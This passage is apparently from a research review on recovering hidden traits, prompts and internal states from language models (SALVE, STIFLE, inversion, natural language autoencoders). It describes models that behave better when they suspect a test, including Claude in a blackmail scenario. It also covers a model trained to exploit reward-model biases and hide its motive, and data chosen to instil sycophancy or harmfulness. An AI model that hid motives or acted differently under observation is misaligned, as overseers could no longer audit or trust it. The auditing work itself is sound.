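Their method for finding a good one, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), has three steps:

1. The researchers fit a *soft prompt*. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers put 128 such lists where the system prompt would go and adjust them, leaving the model's weights alone, until the dataset is as unsurprising as possible. The result need not match any real words.
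2. They ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. It often produces a readable description of the soft prompt, but sometimes a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. They build the description one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 16 continuations of each of four unfinished descriptions. The researchers try all 64 as real system prompts on 256 examples and keep the four with the lowest loss.

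They tested SALVE on numbers from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. The table compares it with three of the eight earlier methods they tried. LARGO also has the model describe a soft prompt, but doesn't choose among many descriptions. GBDA searches for a string of tokens that fits the data. OPRO has GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts based on examples and the scores of its previous attempts.

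| System prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal | How often the model then chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

None of the other five methods named the animal in any run. For one of the cat datasets, SALVE described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Sampling many complete descriptions and keeping the best also succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, so the sentence-by-sentence search wasn't essential here.

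A prompt can fit well without being readable. GBDA's prompts were gibberish, yet they closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the real one, not far behind SALVE's 76%.

In OPRO, GPT-5.4-mini had examples of the same numbers but offered only generic prompts, such as one for a "strict numeric puzzle solver". The model that wrote the numbers could turn them into a true sentence, but not by reading the lists. Fitting the soft prompt had already extracted the information and put it in a form the model could describe. The preference had looked inexpressible only because no reader of the lists could extract it, so this is another case of computation making information usable.

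### Recovery when the student learns nothing

Data can contain a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it doesn't pick up the trait. Hu and colleagues tested four models, each as both teacher and student. Two Llama students barely changed their preferences after training, but SALVE reliably identified the teacher's preferred animal from the same data.

They suspected that the usual training method makes it hard for a student to learn something equivalent to a new system prompt, so they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing. In a separate experiment, they trained only the part of the network that converts input tokens into numbers. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in the two Llama models. Training only the layer that produces the output scores, which has the same number of parameters, had no comparable effect.

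This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether Llama models learn subliminally. Their data may have contained the trait in every case, and the training recipe may have determined whether the student acquired it. It also means a developer can't show that a dataset is clean just by training one student on it and finding no change.

Hidden content can still become too diluted to recover. When the researchers replaced varying amounts of each dataset with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of original data at which students began to prefer it.

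### Traits that did not come from a prompt

The theorem's guarantee that a best-fitting prompt exists holds only when the teacher's trait came from a prompt. If the trait came from steering or changed weights, the best possible prompt may fit the data poorly. Hu and colleagues tested this with steered teachers, running each pairing of three models and nine animals four times. SALVE named the animal in 22 of the 108 runs. In another 36, the search tested a description that named the animal but selected a different description because it fit the numbers better.

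Even 22 may be too high, because a run counted as a success if the right word appeared anywhere in the description. One successful description for eagles was mostly a repeated list of eagles, owls, falcons and hawks. It would also have counted as a success for owls, so an investigator who didn't already know the answer couldn't have picked the right bird from it.

Hu and colleagues suggest that describing a change to a model in a prompt loses detail, because a prompt is less expressive than the change. Hadley and Gultepe offer a related reason, that students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than anything as broad as a meaning. But a preference for eagles takes only a few words to state, however the teacher acquired it. The 86 failures therefore reflect the limits of the method, not of language. A failed recovery elsewhere would be similarly weak evidence that a trait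 can't be put into words.

SALVE did better on hidden content that nobody had generated for the purpose. In *Logit-Linear Selection*, researchers start with existing pairs of responses, one of which a judge preferred. They score each pair by how much a chosen system prompt increases a model's own preference for the same response:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s*) − log p(y⁻ | x, s*)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

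Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The researchers then keep the pairs with the highest scores, after adjusting for length. No single pair needs to mention the trait, because the information is in the selection of pairs.

Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way, once with a prompt for sycophancy and once with a prompt for wanting to harm people. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in all five models they tested, four of which were unrelated to the model that had scored the pairs. To judge SALVE's descriptions, they had a language model read each one and guess five times how the trained model would behave. For nearly every model, at least one of three runs produced a description that usually led to a correct guess. Descriptions from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

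The descriptions also contained made-up material. One for sycophancy correctly included a rule against saying anything negative about people, but added "I'm very judgmental about carbs". Another, from a Llama model, was just a friendly offer of a movie recommendation. Both are fluent, so fluency doesn't help an investigator tell what came from the data and what the model made up.

### A direction instead of a sentence

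Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, proposed a way to find an unknown trait without searching for a prompt. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. They train a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and record how its weights change. They assume the teacher's trait changes the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills the tasks require change them by varying amounts.

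Averaging the changes isn't enough, because the skills usually have larger effects than the trait. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets, STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

When the trait and the skills vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units along the trait direction and by 1, 5 and 9 units along a skill direction. The average change is larger for the skill, at 5 units, than for the trait, at 1. The variances are 0.02 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill, and dividing by them gives 50 for the trait and 0.47 for the skill.

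Egan and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with ten tasks, including number lists, mineral lists, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. When they removed it at the right strength, the animal preference disappeared and performance on the task stayed about the same.

The calculation produces a list of numbers, which someone still has to interpret. Egan and colleagues did this by changing the weights much further along the same line. The student then began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. With still larger changes, its output became incoherent.

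This seems to reveal the subject of the trait more than the attitude. By their formula, the larger changes more than remove the effect of the student's training and push it in the opposite direction, yet its outputs still mentioned the same animal, even when they asked for its least favorite. An investigator might learn that the trait concerns owls but not whether it is a preference for owls or an aversion to them.

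SALVE doesn't require anyone to know the trait in advance either. It needs only one dataset and returns a readable guess, while STIFLE needs several datasets and a training run on each but doesn't depend on the trait fitting into a prompt. That advantage is so far theoretical, because Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences from system prompts. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait. For instance, if every task taught the student to answer briefly, STIFLE might return a direction for brevity.

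### Recovering hidden inputs from text

SALVE looks for an instruction that affected thousands of responses. Researchers have also tried to recover a hidden prompt from the response to it, a task called *language model inversion*. The response usually contains visible clues to the prompt. For example, a recipe for lentil soup suggests that the prompt asked for one, although it may not reveal the exact words.

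Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained a system to recover prompts from the responses of Llama 2 7B Chat. From a single response, it recovered 10.4% of users' prompts word for word. Even with eight responses per system prompt, it recovered only 0.4% of system prompts (2 of 500) word for word. The meaning was much easier to recover. GPT-4o, as judge, gave the recovered system prompts an average score of 94 out of 100, compared with 74 for users' prompts.

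Eight responses can reveal what a system prompt asks for, but not the exact wording of a prompt that long. Accuracy generally fell as prompts got longer. Sometimes the output doesn't contain enough information to identify the prompt. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2", so someone who sees only the "2" can't tell which one the user typed.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, report higher figures. They trained a model to predict each token from the ones that follow it, so it could work backwards from a response to the prompt. With prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, they report 65% exact recovery for a small Qwen model and 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

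These exact-match percentages probably don't measure the share of prompts recovered in full. A fully recovered prompt has perfect token overlap, so the share of such prompts can't exceed the average overlap. Yet in both cases the exact-match score is higher than the overlap score (64.8% against 63.6%, and 17% against 12%). The exact-match score may measure the share of tokens in the right position.

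### What next-token probabilities add

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, explain why next-token probabilities reveal so much more about a prompt than the finished text does. A model calculates the score of each token i by multiplying its final activations h by a fixed list of weights wᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is therefore

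log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each probability ratio gives one linear equation in h, the model's final activations. With enough independent ratios, a reader has all the information in h. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, about 4,600 probabilities should be enough. Someone with those probabilities can learn nearly as much as they could from a probe on the model's last layer.

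Nazir and colleagues trained a model to recover prompts from these probabilities. It recovered 51% of the prompts for Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 21% for a method that used only text. That text-only method recovered 4% in Ye and colleagues' tests on a Llama 2 Chat model, so results depend heavily on the prompts and the training data. For Llama 3 Instruct, the exact recovery rate using probabilities was 33%. System prompts were again much harder to recover.

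Longer responses made the prompt easier to recover. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt could be recovered only after the model had produced "fear" several steps into its response. In the same example, "felt" could be recovered when the model produced the unrelated word "have", so the probabilities contained a clue that the text didn't.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured how much each kind of output helps to recover the input in *GPT, But Backwards*. They searched for an input that reproduces the output, instead of training a model to guess the input. The table gives the share of inputs shorter than four random tokens that they recovered exactly from a model with 33 million parameters.

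| Probabilities available at each step | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The most likely token's | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The 10 most likely tokens' | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| The 100 most likely tokens' | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 tokens' | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The input was recovered less accurately from a hundred tokens of text than from the ten highest probabilities for a single token. In the bottom row, accuracy falls as the output gets longer, although a longer output can't contain less information about the input. The decline must come from the search, which stopped after 1,000 attempts at improvement.

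Length is the main obstacle. Skapars and colleagues used all the probabilities for one output token and a longer search to recover 96% of six-token random inputs from the same small model, but they recovered only 14% of ten-token ones. For the largest model they tested, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the rates were 14% for six tokens and 0% for ten. Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens, and they recovered some natural inputs of up to 17 tokens, but none of the 5,000 in a set of 15- to 24-token inputs that contained made-up personal details.

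### Checking a recovered sentence

When Skapars and colleagues had the probabilities and found an input that reproduced them, that input was always the original. The probabilities provide a clear test, because the right input reproduces them exactly. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the search has to assume an input length and may have assumed the wrong one, or it may have stopped too soon.

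SALVE has no such test. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which an investigator can't calculate without the teacher's prompt. So a description with a loss of 0.437 could be nearly perfect or leave a lot unexplained. The investigator can compare descriptions, or delete a doubtful sentence, such as the one about carbs, and see whether the fit gets worse. That would help remove invented details, but it wouldn't reveal a trait that no description had mentioned.

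Most of these checks also require access that outsiders rarely have. SALVE, STIFLE and the search by Skapars and colleagues need the model's weights, and the method of Nazir and colleagues needs thousands of probabilities at each step. Someone with only a chatbot's replies can often roughly work out its hidden instructions, but can't use these methods to find a preference hidden in its numbers.

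## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Investigators who have a model's weights can also read its activations, which may contain things the model represented but didn't write. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a clear trace of an injected concept in the inner layers of a model that nearly always denied the injection, but they knew what to look for. A probe has the same limitation, because it detects only what someone trained it to detect.

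*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in English without first being given a question about them. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. In a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, the compressed version is a short text.

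### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which works as follows:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The researchers insert h into this prompt where the numbers for a token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description z, which is at most about 500 tokens long.
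3. The other copy, the *reconstructor*, reads z but never sees h. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from. A learned linear adjustment turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written R(z).

Training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average over h and z of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which rewards each description according to how accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the internal state from it.

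The *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE, compares this loss with that of a system that ignores the description and always returns the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose the average squared distance between an activation and h̄ is 0.5, and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, compared with 1 for perfect reconstruction.

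This loss does not require the description to be readable or true. Exact copies of the original model write nonsense at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off partway and list what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

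During joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

A fluent description could still contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time. A code based on exact wording would probably not survive translation, so the reconstructor seems to get most of its information from the descriptions' meaning.

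### Checking descriptions against behavior

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan influenced the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to calculate a steering vector:

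Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding a scaled version of Δ at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

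A vector made from the word "mouse" might only make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the system prompt, then steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the original and edited descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The edit didn't name any numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting particular answers. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and this behavior doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

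The tool also helped researchers find an unsuspected reason why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

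The training data is strong confirmation because it doesn't depend on the NLA. But these are selected cases, so they don't show how often a description misleads investigators.

### Unspoken suspicions of being tested

Developers test models in invented situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one such test, Claude finds out that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

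To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a model judge whether the description of each one referred to a test. They counted a response as test-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test there. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations with users.

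These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. If references to a test were spread evenly, 0.6% of descriptions would be enough to flag 26% of responses. The same rule flagged far fewer conversations from real use, and that comparison is more informative.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered the model away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

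The measure can also miss suspicions. On the blackmail test, Claude openly wrote that it might be in a test in a larger share of responses than the measure flagged. This is partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's open statement didn't mention a test. A description that doesn't mention a suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

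### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

A more practical test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these supposed biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd habits.

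Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions in preliminary tests named the fictitious Oxford study from the training documents.

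The auditors still failed most of the time, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The choice of layer also mattered, since reward models appeared in the output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network but not in the output of NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through.

The hidden motive was easy to put into words, since the model had learned about the biases from documents. The auditors therefore recovered information that language could express but that the model's training had kept out of its self-reports.

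### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain *confabulations*, false details that sound plausible. One description in the rhyming example quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the text "substantial". That rate stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

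They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the original text, and found several signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

- It concerns a general theme, such as Korean history, and not a name or a quotation.
- It also appears in the descriptions of nearby tokens.
- Deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. True claims mattered more to the reconstruction on average, but this sign is too noisy to settle individual cases.

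Most false claims were related to the text, which may be why training doesn't remove them. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still directs the reconstructor toward Korean history.

These results all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but reading the text can't verify a claim about the model's reasoning, such as that the model suspects it is being tested. Repetition may be a less reliable sign that such a claim is true, because the verbalizer could make the same mistaken inference at every token.

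In one case, the timing of a claim affected how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted it. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an *attribution graph*, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. Single claims in the descriptions are unreliable, so the position of a few words is weak evidence for that conclusion.

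### Does the description explain the state or just identify it?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the philosopher Kristina Šekrst and her co-author Barbara Geld argue that a description that allows good reconstruction isn't necessarily a good explanation. Suppose a description contains two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second would then add nothing to the score, and a false claim about the model's purpose could score just as well.

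They interpret the experiment with deleted claims in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. A score that measured truth should penalize both kinds, while a score that measured closeness to the right activation would favor the related ones, as this score did.

The steering experiments are the best evidence against this objection, because changing a word in the description changed the model's behavior as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word just selects a different activation. The change in behavior then shows that the activation influences the answer, but that evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. In the experiment with even numbers, the vector may also have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. If so, the result does not establish whether the original state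 was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give even answers.

This objection seems right about the score, but it weakens the case studies less because they also relied on other evidence. It also matters less when the question is only whether the model represented something that it didn't report. If a description correctly identifies a representation of the reward, it shows that the model left something out of its report, even if the description is wrong about what the representation does. A researcher needs an intervention to conclude that the model gave an even number *because* of the reward.

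The objection is strongest for suspicions of being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts could produce the same results on all three checks as a belief about being tested. Steering toward the idea of a test shows that the verbalizer can detect that idea when researchers add it, but not that the idea was present when they didn't. Because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude, it might also recognize the format of a programming problem and supply the benchmark's name from its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences are possible, but expect fewer of them because the verbalizer receives only one activation and not the whole conversation.

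Šekrst and Geld worry that independent checks are missing where auditors most need them, for hidden motives and deception. But part of the test they propose doesn't require knowing the truth in advance. An auditor could edit only the claim about what a state does, such as by changing "this is a test" to "this is real use". If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that claim. If it changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves worse. This would show whether good behavior in the test depended on the state, but not whether the state was a belief about being tested or a reaction to artificial prompts.

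### What the text fails to recover

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, but this doesn't establish that words can't express the remaining part of the model's state. The FVE was still rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so some of the remainder reflects limited training. Other parts may reflect the length limit, the penalty that preserves the writing style, or reconstructor errors on adequate descriptions.

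Variance also doesn't measure importance. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, one of which indicates whether the model is lying. A description that captured only the other 99 perfectly would have an FVE of 0.99 but omit what an auditor most wants to know. Conversely, much of the unexplained variance could be irrelevant to anything the model does.

Comparisons between models also give a reason not to treat FVE as the share of a model's thoughts that an NLA has translated. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for the two Haiku models, yet its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests of whether they contained known facts. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

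To find content that can't be put into words, researchers would need a specific fact that affects the model's behavior and that another method can read from the activations. Descriptions would also have to keep omitting that fact even with more training and more space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a possible example, a backdoored model that can't state its trigger, although other tools can detect it. They don't know whether an NLA would find such a trigger.

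### Asking an activation a question

*Activation oracles*, a name introduced by Karvonen and colleagues, answer specific questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train them on questions with known answers. For instance, a user tells a model to build its next response around a paradox in quantum mechanics, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. Researchers can use the earlier instruction to answer questions about the model's activations at that point, and the oracle learns to produce the same answer from the activations alone.

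An auditor can ask an oracle about the exact property they care about, while an NLA may use its limited space on something else. But researchers can train an oracle only on facts they can establish independently, and then have to hope that it generalizes to states they can't check. Someone also has to think of the question. Nobody investigating the replies in Russian would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian.

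A question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple changes to the wording of questions raised or lowered the scores by about 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a response on electronic locks, invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. An NLA also invents details, but it isn't given a question that could shape them. The oracles were trained on a single, narrow set of questions, so better training might make them more reliable.

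The two methods can be combined. Oracles that started from an NLA's verbalizer did better than those that started from the unmodified model. However, a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute. Further NLA training didn't reliably improve the oracles, so a better translator of activations isn't necessarily better at answering questions about them.

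Other tools avoid made-up explanations of a model's motives by not producing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out concepts as individual tokens. These tokens can't express how the concepts relate. The token "reward", for example, wouldn't show whether the model expected a reward for even numbers or for odd ones.

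### How far developers rely on these tools

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward monitoring activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, a monitor that reads only their text will miss more of it. According to Lindsey, monitoring activations can help catch problems that a text-only monitor would miss, but it isn't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

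The amount of computation required is another obstacle. At about 500 tokens per description, an NLA would have to generate around 5 million tokens to describe every activation at one layer in a 10,000-token conversation. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

Outside researchers can test the method on open models, since Anthropic has released trained NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia, the platform that hosts them, asked in May 2026 for reliable, hard-to-game benchmarks for NLAs.

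## Is some of what a model has learned impossible to put into words?

Translating a model's internal states into English works only if English has words for them. Some human skills suggest it may not always. Professional chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex, reportedly often can't explain how they tell them apart. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such abilities *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later separated somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, from collective tacit knowledge, such as what a group of friends will find funny, which people pick up by taking part in the group.

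Chick sexing, however, turned out to be fairly easy to describe. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told novices where to look on a chick and which shape indicates a male. The novices then judged photographs about as accurately as experts. So an expert's failure to explain a skill doesn't show that nobody can explain it. The strong claim about tacit knowledge is that some good judgments rest on criteria that nobody could state at a usable length.

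### Written criteria against trained judgment

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested something close to this claim. They collected 2.8 million texts whose reception they could look up, such as software changes that maintainers accepted or rejected, papers that won prizes, and jokes that readers upvoted. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. They compared three kinds of model:

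- The *verifiable* model uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass.
- The *articulated* model also uses criteria written in words, such as whether a proof justifies every step. A language model acts as judge and scores each text on each criterion.
- The *full* model is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained directly on the texts and their reception, so it can use features that nobody has named.

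They treat a preference as a sum:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + unarticulated part + noise and personal taste

The *verifiability gap* is the articulated model's advantage over the verifiable one, and the *articulability gap* is the full model's advantage over the articulated one. Since an AUC of 0.5 is guessing, the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

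articulated share = (articulated AUC − 0.5) / (full AUC − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, this is 0.165/0.292, or 57%, which leaves a gap of 43%.

| Outcome to predict | Verifiable AUC | Articulated AUC | Full AUC | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a software change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
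| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Bounties for mathematics answers | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |
| Placement on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

The gap affects which texts a model would choose. When the full and articulated models picked different papers from the same group, the full model picked the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the articulated model did.

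According to Spangher and colleagues, written criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. These figures seem to be averages for whole fields, since one coding task, acceptance of software changes, falls well below 85%. They cover only the 28 of 42 tasks that had a usable full model.

Their descriptions of humor seem to conflict. They place it in the less articulable group, but also call it highly articulable and say in a footnote that words can explain jokes. Their scores for five humor tasks imply shares from 68% to 96%, averaging about 83%. This puts humor just below the 85% line and much closer to journalism than to peer review, which averages 61%. Humor stands out more because a program can check only about a third of what the written criteria capture, the lowest figure of the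 seven fields.

### Criteria that the search missed

A gap might only mean that nobody had thought of the right criteria. To find them, the researchers showed language models texts with known outcomes and asked for criteria that might predict them. Later rounds concentrated on texts whose outcomes the existing criteria had predicted wrongly. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and by then adding more criteria was barely raising it.

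To estimate the value of criteria they hadn't found, they used *capture-recapture*, a method from ecology. If most of the fish in a biologist's net already have tags from earlier catches, the biologist has probably caught most of the fish in the lake. Similarly, if 40 of the last 100 proposed criteria are new, the next proposal has about a 40% chance of being new. Suppose the search has raised the AUC by 0.03 so far. If valuable criteria tend to turn up early, the missing 40% should be worth no more, in proportion, than the 60% already found. They could then add at most

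0.03 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.02

For story upvotes, the same calculation gave a limit of 0.009, far below the gap of 0.127.

That limit was too low. When the researchers added criteria from three other published search methods, the AUC rose by 0.038, to 0.703. The added criteria exceeded the limit on ten of the thirteen tasks that allowed this comparison. The researchers also tested the limit by cutting searches short and checking what the remaining rounds added. They report in the main text that the limit held at all 30 cutoffs, but give a count of only 18 in the appendix.

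Adding the extra criteria and allowing for undiscovered ones reduced the average gap on the thirteen tasks from 38% to 21%. The gap disappeared for the BBC's most-read articles and nearly disappeared for changes to government rules. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from an incomplete search for criteria. Human experts wrote no criteria for the study, and theirs might narrow the gap further.

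### Cues unrelated to quality

The full model can also gain an unfair advantage from *spurious* cues, which predict how people received a text without reflecting its quality. The researchers looked for these in three ways. They scrambled the words of each text, because a criterion meant to measure a joke's timing shouldn't predict upvotes once the words are out of order. They checked whether a criterion still predicted reception among texts that were alike on a suspected cue, such as length. Finally, they had a language model judge whether each criterion concerned the work itself or only its circumstances.

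Depending on the cue, they compared only texts that shared it, deleted it from the texts, or statistically subtracted its effect from the models' scores. To check their tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the tests detected this cue.

Subtracting 70 spurious cues lowered the full model's AUC for story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, which is still higher than the written criteria's AUC. But on ten of the thirteen tasks where Spangher and colleagues tried this, the full model's score fell to the level of the written criteria or below. They consider those ten results uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality that accompanies a cue such as length. That's a fair point, but we still don't know how much of those ten gaps comes from spurious cues. The shares in the table use the full model's scores before this subtraction.

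### Why the gap is not yet tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, because they ruled out only some of the other explanations, which doesn't establish that words can't express what is left. For example, combining seven judges raised the articulated model's AUC by no more than 0.005 on two tasks, so a weak judge doesn't seem to cause the gap on those tasks.

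The gap is also a difference between two particular trained systems. The data-processing inequality implies that criteria derived from a set of texts can't contain more information than the texts, yet on one fiction task the articulated model scored higher than the full one (0.605 against 0.593). The full model was still improving with more data on some tasks, so a better full model might reveal a larger gap.

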